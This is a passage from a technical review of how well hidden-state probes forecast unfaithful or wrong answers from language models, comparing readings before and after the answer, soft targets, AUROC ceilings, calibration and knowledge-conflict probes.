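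A soft target of 0.3 has the same effect as ten copies of the prompt, three labeled wrong and seven labeled right, so it gives the probe ten times as many graded answers as a single label. Miftakhova and Zaytsev derive an error bound in which the noise from sampling shrinks with the square root of the total number of answers, while another part of the error depends on the number of different prompts. For a fixed number of sampled answers, the bound is lower when they are spread over more prompts. Their main experiment compares soft targets only with greedy labels, so it cannot separate the benefit of sampling from the benefit of having ten times as many answers.

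### Whether the test measures faithfulness

Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested five open models with up to 9 billion parameters: three Qwen models from Alibaba, Llama-2-7B, and Gemma-4-E2B from Google. The test sets contained 1,057 questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD), 1,500 questions that people typed into Google (Natural Questions), and 1,500 questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA).

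The paper describes the errors as factual, but the task is reading comprehension. Each prompt contained an instruction to give a short answer "using the information from the paragraph", followed by the passage and the question, so a model did not have to recall the answer from its training.

Adding a passage to a prompt changes the error rate to be forecast. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, researchers tested a model on the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The model's forecast probability of answering correctly rose from 18 percent with the question alone to 78 percent when the researchers added an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

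The SQuAD results measure faithfulness imperfectly. The grader checks whether an answer matches a reference taken from the passage. An answer that contradicts the passage will usually fail, but a supported answer in unexpected words may fail too. A model can also ignore the passage and pass by answering from memory, because the passages come from Wikipedia, which is usually right. Distinguishing answers based on the passage from answers based on memory would require false passages, such as the one that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. Still, the probes forecast failures to answer from a supplied text, which is closer to forecasting unfaithful outputs than to forecasting recall errors.

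A smaller experiment used RAGTruth, a collection of longer responses written from supplied material. The labels mark content that the source does not support, so this experiment comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Attention probes that read only the prompt reached AUROCs of 0.56, 0.67 and 0.65 on three models. Miftakhova and Zaytsev had no automatic grader for these responses, so they could not train with soft targets.

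### What soft targets added

The table gives AUROCs on the three main datasets. "Greedy label" and "soft target" refer to attention probes. The linear probe averages the last layer's hidden states over the prompt. This design comes from FactCheckmate, which is also meant to prevent the errors it forecasts.

| Dataset and model | Linear, before answer | Greedy label, before answer | Soft target, before answer | Soft target, after answer |
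|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD: Qwen2.5-3B | 0.565 | 0.654 | 0.692 | 0.801 |
| SQuAD: Qwen2.5-7B | 0.586 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.833 |
| SQuAD: Qwen3.5-9B | 0.703 | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.875 |
| SQuAD: Llama-2-7B | 0.640 | 0.739 | 0.770 | 0.821 |
| SQuAD: Gemma-4-E2B | 0.654 | 0.732 | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| Natural Questions: Qwen2.5-3B | 0.586 | 0.628 | 0.663 | 0.680 |
| Natural Questions: Qwen2.5-7B | 0.634 | 0.690 | 0.712 | 0.744 |
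| Natural Questions: Qwen3.5-9B | 0.639 | 0.790 | 0.815 | 0.773 |
| Natural Questions: Llama-2-7B | 0.615 | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.744 |
| Natural Questions: Gemma-4-E2B | 0.594 | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| HotpotQA: Qwen2.5-3B | 0.569 | 0.544 | 0.625 | 0.681 |
| HotpotQA: Qwen2.5-7B | 0.566 | 0.581 | 0.588 | 0.727 |
| HotpotQA: Qwen3.5-9B | 0.588 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| HotpotQA: Llama-2-7B | 0.596 | 0.601 | 0.655 | 0.728 |
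| HotpotQA: Gemma-4-E2B | 0.566 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.693 |

Two simpler baselines did worse than the soft-target probes in nearly every case. Predicting from the word count of the question and passage gave AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60, and asking the model to judge its own chances gave 0.48 to 0.61.

Most of the improvement over the linear probe comes from the attention mechanism, which raised AUROC by an average of 0.086 across the 15 model-dataset pairs with greedy labels. Soft targets added another 0.027. The linear probe here averages all the prompt tokens, so these figures don't show how an attention probe compares with one that reads only the last token, like the probe Ji and colleagues used.

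A gain of about 0.03 on one test set of this size could be noise, but soft targets scored higher in 13 of the 15 pairs and tied in the other two, and the advantage was statistically significant across the pairs. The HotpotQA results need more caution because, for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, the greedy-label and soft-target probes have the same AUROC to four decimal places, which is unlikely if they were separate probes trained on different labels.

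In another experiment on HotpotQA, increasing the number of samples from three to ten raised Llama-2-7B's AUROC from 0.575 to 0.591. But the main table gives 0.655 for the same model and dataset with ten samples. That difference of 0.064 is larger than almost every gain from soft targets in the table, so details of the training or evaluation may matter as much as the choice of label.

Soft targets also failed on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attention probe's AUROC fell from 0.744 with greedy labels to 0.570 with soft targets. Soft targets may therefore help only on questions where the model writes its own answer.

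The last column of the table shows the AUROC of the same kind of probe when it reads the answer too. On average, this probe scored higher than the one that reads only the prompt, by 0.043 on SQuAD, 0.065 on HotpotQA and 0.004 on Natural Questions, where the forecast from the prompt was better for Qwen3.5-9B. The paper reports the first two gaps as 4.32 and 6.55 percent, but these are differences in AUROC points; relative to the scores after the answer, the gaps are about 5 and 9 percent. Miftakhova and Zaytsev suggest that forecasts work best when answers are short and tightly constrained, because less then depends on how the model writes the answer.

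### The ceiling on a forecast

If a model's answers vary from run to run, even a perfect forecast of its error rate will sometimes rate a good output as riskier than a bad one. Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts once each. It fails on 20 percent of runs for half of the prompts and on 60 percent for the other half. The riskier half will produce about 300 bad and 200 good answers, and the safer half about 100 bad and 400 good ones.

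Now consider a forecaster who knows every prompt's true error rate. AUROC compares a random bad answer with a random good one:

- The bad answer comes from the riskier half and the good one from the safer half with probability 300/400 × 400/600 = 0.50. The forecaster ranks these pairs correctly.
- Both come from the same half with probability 0.42. They have the same forecast, so each tie counts as half correct and adds 0.21 in total.
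- In the remaining 0.08, the bad answer comes from the safer half, and the forecaster ranks the pair wrongly.

The AUROC is 0.50 + 0.21 = 0.71, even though the forecasts are as accurate as possible. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* that no score computed from the prompt can beat a ranking by the true rates. A hidden state at the end of the prompt depends only on the prompt and the model, so using a larger probe or a better layer cannot exceed this limit.

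The ceiling depends on how much the error rates differ between prompts. If D is the average difference between the rates of two randomly chosen prompts and π is the overall share of bad outputs,

highest possible AUROC = ½ + D / [4π(1 − π)]

In the example, D is 0.2 and π is 0.4, which again gives a ceiling of 0.71. If every prompt had the same error rate, D would be 0 and no forecast could beat chance. The ceiling would be 1 if every prompt either always or never failed.

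Medical risk scores have the same limit. van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, simulated 100,000 people whose risk scores were exactly right. The AUROC was 0.83 when the risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, 0.72 when spread evenly from 0 to 50 percent, and 0.67 when they followed a normal distribution. Many researchers would call an AUROC of 0.67 poor or moderate, although no better one was possible in that simulation.

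The ceiling applies when the outcomes are sampled answers. A greedy answer is the same on every run, so a perfect forecast of greedy outcomes could reach an AUROC of 1. The ceiling also doesn't apply if the evaluator converts each prompt's error rate into a yes-or-no label. In the example, if "bad" means an error rate above 50 percent, the same forecaster separates the two halves perfectly, for an AUROC of 1. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* uses that kind of label, so its AUROC of 0.864 on trivia questions is not directly comparable with a score on individual answers.

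An evaluator can estimate the ceiling from repeated samples, but putting the observed error rates directly into the formula can give too high an estimate. Suppose every prompt has a true error rate of 40 percent, so the real ceiling is 0.5. With ten samples per prompt, some prompts will have two errors and others six by chance, and the formula will give about 0.68. A safer check is to rank the prompts by their error rates in five samples and compute the AUROC on the other five. This tends to underestimate the ceiling, because five samples give only a rough ranking.

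### Checking forecasts against error rates

A perfect forecast can have a modest AUROC, so an evaluation should also check whether forecast risks match observed error rates. The table below compares three sets of forecasts for the 1,000 prompts in the example. The calibration error is the average gap between forecast and true rates, and the Brier score is computed on single answers.

| Forecast for the safer and riskier halves | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
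|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% (the true rates) | 0.71 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 5% and 90% | 0.71 | 0.225 | 0.256 |
| 40% and 40% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |

The overconfident forecasts rank the prompts as well as the true rates do, but their Brier score is worse than that of a constant 40 percent forecast. An evaluator needs both AUROC and calibration to tell the three sets of forecasts apart.

When each forecast is scored against a single answer, the expected Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the true error rate p, plus the average of p(1 − p). The second term comes from the randomness of the answers, so no forecast can reduce it. In the example it is 0.20, which is the expected score even for forecasts that match the true rates. Comparing each forecast with the share of errors in ten fresh samples would reduce this term to 0.02 and make inaccurate forecasts much easier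 to detect.

In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in real probes. They sampled five answers to each of 3,000 mathematics problems in ten languages and trained probes to forecast the share that would be correct. Qwen3-4B's success rate ranged from 14.5 percent in Swahili to 71.6 percent in English. They trained one probe on English prompts and another on the same number of prompts spread over all ten languages, then tested both on the nine non-English languages.

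The English and multilingual probes had similar AUROCs, 0.729 and 0.741, but their calibration errors were 0.125 and 0.043. A developer who looked only at AUROC would see little reason to prefer the multilingual probe, although its forecasts were much closer to the actual success rates. Paganelli and colleagues compute AUROC over individual samples, so a problem with three correct answers out of five counts as three successes and two failures. This uses all the samples but does not remove the ceiling on AUROC.

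A probe's design can also affect its calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested probes on a model that predicts real-world events. Probes that read the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76. Across the positions tested, attention probes ranked the model's answers well but were persistently overconfident. Probes that summarize how the numbers in the hidden states vary together ranked the answers equally well and were much better calibrated.

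Soft targets might reduce that overconfidence, since they penalize a forecast near 0 or 1 when the model's answers are mixed. Miftakhova and Zaytsev report AUROC but not calibration. They also decided when to stop training by using AUROC on validation data, which stays the same if every forecast becomes more extreme without changing the order. Their results support using the probe to rank prompts by risk, but a developer who wants to read a score of 0.3 as a 30 percent chance of error would first have to compare the scores with error rates on new prompts.

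## Reading before the answer compared with reading the answer

Miftakhova and Zaytsev's probes gained, on average, only a few hundredths of AUROC from reading the answer as well as the prompt. Other studies report different losses in performance from reading early, and one reports that for some models reading early works better than reading later.

### Seven models, position by position

*Before the First Token* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, on 500 trivia questions. The questions came with no passage for an answer to contradict, so the errors are factual errors. The models used greedy decoding, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. Linear probes read the hidden states at five positions, from position 0, before the model generates any output,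 to position 4, four tokens later.

| Model | Correct answers | AUROC at position 0 | AUROC at position 4 | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 12% | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.864 |
| Pythia-160M | 9% | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.596 |
| Pythia-410M | 17% | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.680 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28% | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 24% | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.054 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 39% | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.989 |
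| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.038 |

Roy and colleagues conclude that the three smallest models have no usable signal at any position, and that in most of the larger ones the signal peaks before the first token and then fades. The table supports neither claim well. The p-values compare the two positions with each other, not with chance, and GPT-2 Small's AUROC of 0.619 at position 0 is higher than that of Pythia-6.9B, a model almost 60 times its size. Pythia-160M is closer to chance, but it answered only about 45 questions correctly, so its AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.09.

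The claim that the signal fades depends on two p-values below 0.05, out of seven tests. If the positions were equally informative in every model, seven independent tests would still produce at least one such p-value about 30 percent of the time. The Holm–Bonferroni correction accounts for this by first comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If the p-value is above that limit, no difference is significant. Here the smallest p-value is 0.012 and the limit is 0.05/7, or about 0.007, so none of the seven differences is significant after correction. Roy and colleagues report that the difference for Pythia-1.4B is, but that would be true only with four tests or fewer. Their p-values are probably also too small, because they come from comparing cross-validation folds, which share much of their training data.

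Even a real decline might not mean that reading the answer is worse, because a late reading at a fixed position can miss the most useful tokens. The expected answers were often only one or two tokens long, so by position 4 a model may have finished its answer and moved on to something else. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found a strong signal right after the prompt and the strongest one at the tokens that state the answer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gets better results from the end of the first sentence than from the last token of the output, since models often state the answer early.

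### Probes against output confidence

Roy and colleagues also compared their probes with output confidence, which is computed from the probabilities the model assigns to its own output. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.671 and output confidence reached 0.752. Confidence was better for every model above 410 million parameters, and its largest lead over the best probe was 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B. Elsewhere they report that lead as 0.157, but that compares confidence with the probe at position 4, which was not the best one.

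A monitor that has to act before generation can use only position 0, where the Qwen probe scored 0.630. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, that is a d' of 0.47, about half the 0.96 for output confidence. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the probe would catch about 12 percent of the wrong answers and output confidence about 25 percent. (The paper interprets Pythia-1.4B's AUROC of 0.663 as flagging 66.3 percent of hallucinations. AUROC is not a hit rate, and under the same assumptions the probe would catch about 15 percent.)

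Roy and colleagues see timing as the advantage of probes, since shifting the hidden states along the probe's direction corrected no answers. This advantage may be small for short answers. The probabilities of the first answer token are also available at the end of the prompt, so an operator can check the model's confidence in that token before showing any output. When the answer is one or two tokens long, confidence in the first token already makes up much of the output confidence.

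A probe can outperform output confidence, but its lead depends heavily on how confidence is measured. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested four models on medical questions, using a probe that read the question before the model generated any answer tokens. The probe's AUROC was 0.13 to 0.31 higher than that of token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of self-consistency, the agreement among several sampled answers. P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true, did much better than either. The probe led it by 0.05 and 0.04 on the two smaller models, but the two methods were within 0.01 of each other on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

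### The same answers read at two positions

A more direct way to measure the cost of reading early is to keep the answers and labels fixed and move only the probe. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, did this with three models that answered questions from a supplied passage. Singh ran each prompt and its answer through the model once more, saved the hidden states at the last prompt token and the last answer token, and trained separate linear probes on each. These are the results for English:

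| Model | Answers labeled faithful | AUROC at last prompt token | AUROC at last answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 0.769 | 0.811 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.9% | 0.755 | 0.894 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 0.771 | 0.837 |

Reading the answer improved the probe's score in all three models, by 0.04 to 0.14. The late probe probably does better because the last prompt token's vector lacks some of the relevant information, or holds it in a form that a linear probe cannot use. The advantage cannot come from learning which of several possible answers the model sampled, because the models used greedy decoding and the prompt therefore already determined the answer.

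Some of the gain from reading the answer may come from errors in the labels. Singh marks an answer as faithful if its word overlap with the reference, measured by F1, is at least 0.5. A correct five-word answer scores 0.33 against a one-word reference, so Singh labels it "hallucinated". A probe that reads the answer can detect its length and predict this grading error, which is harder to do from the prompt.

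Singh also reports much higher scores in Hindi, up to 0.968 before the answer and 0.990 after it. But only 17 of Mistral's answers to 2,242 Hindi questions were labeled faithful, so its Hindi AUROC depends on how those 17 happened to rank, and the English comparison is more reliable.

Probes that read only the prompt sometimes fail. One independent researcher used Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states across all layers before generation and got an AUROC of 0.462, slightly below chance. The researcher suggested that the model had not yet committed to an answer. Singh got 0.769 with a model of the same family, which makes that explanation doubtful, although the tasks differ. A probe with that many inputs can also fail because it fits chance patterns in its training data.

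### Prompt Embedding Probes

A better detector might compensate for reading the model's internal state before the answer. Mrykhin and Malykh designed Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP) to improve on the ordinary linear probe. PEP inserts a few vectors among the token vectors at the model's input, runs the text through the unchanged model, and applies a linear probe to one hidden state. Training adjusts the inserted vectors and the probe's weights together so that errors become easier to detect from how the model processes the text. With five inserted vectors of 4,096 numbers each, PEP trains 24,577 numbers, including those in the probe.

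The tests of PEP used three sizes of Qwen3 and questions from trivia, school mathematics and medical exams. The main results come from a reading at the second-to-last token, after the model has processed the answer. Each table cell gives the linear probe's AUROC first and PEP's second.

| Model | Trivia | Mathematics | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.766 / 0.793 | 0.821 / 0.879 | 0.514 / 0.519 |
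| Qwen3-8B | 0.762 / 0.856 | 0.776 / 0.839 | 0.700 / 0.734 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.755 / 0.868 | 0.704 / 0.783 | 0.737 / 0.838 |

PEP was better in every combination, by an average of 0.064, though the difference for the smallest model on medical questions is well within the noise. Mrykhin and Malykh then moved PEP to the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. It still beat the *late* linear probe in eight of the nine combinations.

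This result is good for early monitoring, but it does not show that waiting for the answer adds nothing. The comparison changes both the detector and the reading position, so PEP's better design may outweigh the loss from reading early. Comparing early PEP with late PEP would isolate the effect of position, though it would somewhat favor the late reading because Mrykhin and Malykh chose PEP's settings for that position. The best layer can differ between the two positions. For Qwen3-32B, the median best layer was 53 before the answer and 57 after it.

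PEP also takes more compute to train, up to about 27 hours on one high-end GPU for the largest model on mathematics, and it transfers to new datasets little better than the linear probes. When tested on the dataset left out of its training, it scored 0.625 on trivia, 0.527 on medical questions and 0.516 on mathematics, where the linear probe did better.

In another of their experiments, each model's detector scored trivia answers written by other models. The detector built on Qwen3-32B, the largest model, was usually the best, even on answers from a smaller model. A large model may have learned more of the correct answers, which would help its detector recognize wrong ones. A monitor that reads only the prompt has no answer to check in this way.

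### People's confidence before and after they respond

Psychologists distinguish prospective judgments, in which people predict whether they will be right, from retrospective ones, in which they rate a response they have already given. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, compared the two. Participants worked on an anagram for 20 seconds, saw a word for about a third of a second and decided whether it was the solution. One group rated their confidence before seeing the word, another after seeing it but before deciding, and a third after deciding. The analysis covered 86 people.

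When people rated their confidence after deciding, each step up the four-point scale multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 1.9. The multiplier was 1.5 for people who had seen the word but not yet responded, and 1.3 for those who had not seen it. The group that had seen the word but not responded is the closest parallel to a pre-generation reading, since the monitor has the whole question but no answer. The evidence that this group differs from those who had already decided is weaker (one-sided p = 0.046) than the evidence for the group that had not seen the word.

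*Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016) measured metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates a person's correct responses from their wrong ones. Its 39 participants judged which of two circles contained more dots. Confidence after the choice had a higher AUROC than predictions made before it, which were indistinguishable from chance. Overconfidence was similar in both, so the predictions discriminated worse but were not clearly more biased. However, participants made their predictions before they saw the dots, and every trial was equally difficult, so they had almost nothing to base a prediction on, whereas a probe at the end of a prompt has much more information.

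Some research on the timing of judgments measures bias rather than sensitivity. In *The Role of Answer Justification in Multiple-Choice Testing*, students who took an ordinary multiple-choice test overestimated their scores before the test and estimated them more accurately afterward. This change in bias could happen even if the students were no better at telling which of their answers were right.

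The comparison with people is loose because participants in these experiments rated their own performance, whereas a probe learns from hundreds or thousands of graded answers. The human results make it plausible that responding produces new evidence about whether the response is right, but they can't be used to predict how much a probe will gain from that evidence.

### How to compare the two readings fairly

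A fair comparison uses the same prompts, generated answers and labels for both readings, as Singh's does. Each detector's layer and other settings should also be chosen for the position it reads, using data separate from the test set.

If the model samples several answers per question, the evaluator should also report how well each detector ranks answers to the same question. A pre-generation monitor gives all of these answers the same score, so its AUROC on same-question pairs is exactly 0.5. This weakness has little effect on the usual pooled AUROC. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested a certainty score called the logit gap on sampled reasoning and found an AUROC of 0.801 for pairs from different questions but 0.583 for pairs from the same question. About 99 percent of all pairs came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC was 0.799, and replacing 0.583 with 0.5 would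 lower it by less than 0.001. An early monitor can therefore match a late one on pooled AUROC and still be no help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

The evaluator also has to state what information each detector received. The label "before the answer" can be wrong. In one method that *PARALLAX* examined, the hidden state described as "before" already encoded the answer's text. Simple baselines should get the same information as the probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a baseline using four measures of difficulty transferred better than every hidden-state probe when both could use only the prompt.

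*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies this rule partway through an answer, in models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. In one test, a probe read the hidden states after 48 output tokens, when about three quarters of the training answers had not yet stated a result. The baseline was DeBERTa, a small language model trained to predict correctness from the text of the prompt and those same 48 tokens. On 237 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe and DeBERTa both had an AUROC of 0.738. If DeBERTa had seen only the prompt, it would have scored 0.5, because both answers in a pair share a prompt, and the probe's result would have looked like evidence of information that the text did not contain.

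## Forecasting when a model will contradict its context

If a user supplies a document that says the 2024 Olympics were held on Mars, the model can say where they were held based on either the document or its training. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. A monitor for unfaithful outputs could look for such conflicts in the model's hidden states, since the model may be more likely to depart from a document that disagrees with what it learned. But the model may still follow the document, so detecting a conflict isn't enough to forecast that the output will contradict it.

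In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained two probes on Llama-3-8B's activations at the last prompt token. Each prompt paired a question with a passage that either supported or contradicted the model's own answer. The first probe distinguished these two kinds of prompt with about 90 percent accuracy and did best around layer 14 of 32. The second, trained only on prompts with a contradicting passage, predicted whether the model would give the passage's answer or its own, and did best around layer 16. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model represents a conflict before it selects a source, though a gap of two layers is weak evidence for that order.

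Only the second probe forecasts unfaithful outputs. The first could be just as accurate for a model that always followed the passage.

### A probe for conflicting tool lists

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that call tools, such as a program that returns the weather. The prompt contains a user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the names of its arguments (the inputs it needs). A model that calls a tool missing from the list contradicts its context. The study's error measure also counts calls to a listed tool that does the wrong job, so it is somewhat broader than unfaithfulness.

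Qi and colleagues removed the tool list and sampled ten calls for each request to find out which tool names a model would produce without the list. They define prior strength as the share of those calls that used the most common tool name. It averaged 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the model tended to make up the same name repeatedly for a given request.

They then wrote two versions of each prompt. In the aligned version, the correct tool has the name that the model prefers, such as "fetch_weather_info". In the conflicting version, an equivalent tool has a different name, such as "geo_obs_historical", and a reworded description. The model can complete the request in both versions, but on 300 requests, Llama-3.1-8B chose a wrong or nonexistent tool in about 5.5 percent of the aligned prompts and 50.5 percent of the conflicting ones.

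The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state of the last input token, trained to tell aligned prompts from conflicting ones. Qi and colleagues used 1,200 requests, kept 240 for testing, and put all versions of a request on the same side of the split. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was highest at layer 20 of 32, at 87.2 percent. A second probe, for conflicts over argument names, reached 79.4 percent.

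When the researchers removed the tool list and left only the request, accuracy fell to 53.2 percent for tool choice and 51.0 percent for argument names. They take this as evidence that the probes depend on how the tool list relates to the model's tendencies. But accuracy was almost certain to fall, because most requests appear in both an aligned and a conflicting version. Without the tool list the two versions are identical, so no probe could separate them.

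A more informative control tests whether the probe simply reacts to unfamiliar wording. Qi and colleagues wrote a third version of the prompt in which the new name, such as "retrieve_weather_data", differs just as much in spelling but keeps the meaning. The probe's average score was 0.24 for aligned prompts, 0.41 for this version and 0.81 for conflicting prompts, so unfamiliar wording seems to explain some of the signal but not most of it. The probe may also partly detect that no name on the list fits the request, since "geo_obs_historical" is a poor description of a weather tool.

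### How a conflict detector can pass for a forecaster

Suppose a detector recognizes every conflict but has no other information about the output. The table applies Llama-3.1-8B's error rates to 1,000 prompts of each kind and counts every tool-choice error as unfaithful.

| | Output unfaithful | Output faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict present | 505 | 495 |
| Conflict absent | 55 | 945 |

The detector raises an alarm on every prompt in the top row. It catches 505 of the 560 unfaithful outputs (H = 0.90) and raises false alarms on 495 of the 1,440 faithful ones (F = 0.34). For a detector with only two possible scores,

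AUROC = ½ + (H − F)/2 = 0.78

Within the top row, however, every prompt has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The detector looks useful over all inputs because conflicts make errors more common. But it cannot predict which conflicts will lead to errors, so it would not help a developer whose prompts all contain conflicts.

### Forecasts within the conflicting prompts

Qi and colleagues ranked only the conflicting prompts by probe score and divided them into five equal groups. Llama-3.1-8B chose a wrong tool in 19.6 percent of cases in the lowest group and 81.2 percent in the highest. The researchers report that the rate rises from each group to the next, but give only these two rates. The AUROC was 0.84 for this model and ranged from 0.80 to 0.88 across six models. Errors in argument names were harder to forecast, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.78. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of these errors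 rose from 8.4 percent in the lowest group to 35.6 percent in the highest.

A pure conflict detector would have scored 0.5 on this test, so the probe's score carries information about the outcome. The amount is less certain because the group rates and the AUROC are not very consistent. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width and half the outputs are bad, the AUROC of 0.84 implies error rates of about 10 and 90 percent in the lowest- and highest-scoring groups. Under the same assumptions, the group rates of 20 and 81 percent imply an AUROC of about 0.76.

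The probe's forecast may also depend more on how strongly the request suggests one particular tool than on the conflict. When Qi and colleagues grouped conflicting prompts by this prior strength instead of by probe score, Llama-3.1-8B's error rates in the five groups were 18.3, 35.0, 52.4, 67.8 and 79.0 percent. The spread was almost the same as with the probe score, although they measured prior strength without showing the model any tool list.

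Such a forecast would still be useful, and a probe takes much less compute than sampling ten calls. To find out what the tool list adds, the researchers would need a probe that reads only the request and predicts errors within the conflicting prompts. Their request-only control instead tests whether a probe can detect the conflict.

### Corrupted steps in arithmetic

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) also tested both detection and forecasting, but their forecasts were no better than chance. They used arithmetic problems with two to four steps. The prompt includes answers to earlier steps, written as if the model had given them, and in the corrupted version one of these answers is wrong, such as being off by one or ten times too large.

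Goel and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell corrupted prompts from clean versions of the same problems. Its best AUROC on each of five model variants, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, was between 0.985 and 0.997. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 on types of error left out of its training. Some of this success may come from the visible text, because a probe reached about 0.91 using only the average of the token vectors at the model's input, before any layer had processed them.

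They then tested whether the same probe's scores could predict failure among the corrupted prompts. A failure was a wrong final answer to a problem the model had solved with the clean prompt. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.53.

This label makes the result harder to interpret. The models solved 23 to 31 percent of the clean problems, and under the paper's formula a problem does not count as a failure if the model gets both versions wrong. For Qwen3-4B without extended reasoning, the reported percentages match 25 correct answers out of 86 with clean prompts and 24 out of 86 with corrupted ones. The model therefore got at least 37 problems wrong both times, and a probe that correctly predicted those errors would be scored lower for doing so.

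The sample is also small, with at most 25 failures among 86 problems, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.13 or more. That margin is too wide to rule out a weak forecast, but an AUROC of 0.84 for these failures would very likely have been detected.

### Whether the two studies disagree

The studies differ in more than their results:

| | Tool lists | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe learned to detect | A tool name that differs from the model's preferred one | A wrong answer to an earlier step |
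| Outcome to forecast | A wrong or nonexistent tool | A wrong answer where the clean prompt led to a right one |
| Usual relation of the bad output to the prompt | Contradicts it | Follows it |
| Reading position | Last input token, just before the call | Last prompt token or an average over the prompt, sometimes several steps before the final answer |
| AUROC within conflicting prompts | 0.80 to 0.88 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

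The arithmetic study differs most in its label. If a prompt contains a false intermediate result and the model carries it into the final answer, the output is faithful to the context but factually wrong. The model has to contradict its context to answer correctly, so the study does not measure forecasts of unfaithful outputs. This reversal cannot explain the chance-level scores, because swapping the labels would only change an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53.

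More likely, the two conflict scores measure different things. In the tool study, conflicts vary in strength. When a model only weakly prefers one tool name, a new name conflicts little with that preference and errors are less common, so a probe that registers the strength of the conflict can also forecast the outcome. In the arithmetic study, a step counts as corrupted because its number is wrong, whatever the model would have calculated. The probe may recognize an inconsistent number equally well whether or not the model goes on to use it.

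The probe raised an alarm on 96 to 100 percent of the corrupted prompts, so alarms alone can do little to separate failures from successes. In another test, Goel and colleagues had the model recalculate the earlier step and put the new answer into the prompt. The alarm rate fell to between 32 and 39 percent, but accuracy did not improve to match. The corruption that the probe detects is therefore probably not the main cause of many of the wrong answers.

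It may also matter when the monitor takes its reading. A tool call follows almost immediately, whereas some arithmetic problems still require several steps, each of which can go wrong. Neither study varied the distance between the reading and the output while keeping the task the same, so its effect is unknown.

The results are compatible, since a conflict signal can forecast the outcome in one task and fail to in another. Both studies also reused a probe trained to detect conflicts. A score of 0.5 means that this probe's output does not predict failure, but a probe trained on the outcomes, like Zhao and colleagues' second one, might find information that the conflict probe missed.

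### Conflict probes in retrieval and hallucination detection

A conflict detector can help prevent unfaithful outputs even if it cannot forecast them. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses one to improve retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents found by a search. GPT-4o splits the documents into single statements, the model reads each statement by itself, and a probe labels it as agreeing or conflicting with the model's knowledge. The probe's accuracy was 97 to 98 percent on facts from the dataset it was trained on and 80 to 89 percent on three sets of questions with supplied passages. Because the model reads each statement without the user's question, the probe cannot forecast the answer to that question.

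The system marks the conflicting statements, and additional training makes the model pay more attention to them. On the FaithEval benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 (here, word overlap between the answer and the reference) was 60.3 with a probe that labeled statements at random and 74.4 with a probe that was 86.7 percent accurate. Answers were more faithful when conflict detection was better, although the system never had to predict which conflicts would lead to unfaithful answers.

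Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2026), in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested whether a probe for conflicts also detects hallucinations. They repeated the first experiment by Zhao and colleagues, reaching about 80 percent accuracy, and applied the resulting probes to sets of hallucinated answers, where the AUROCs were close to 0.5. In the opposite direction, a hallucination probe for Falcon-7B had an AUROC of 0.655 on trivia questions but only 0.517 at detecting conflicts.

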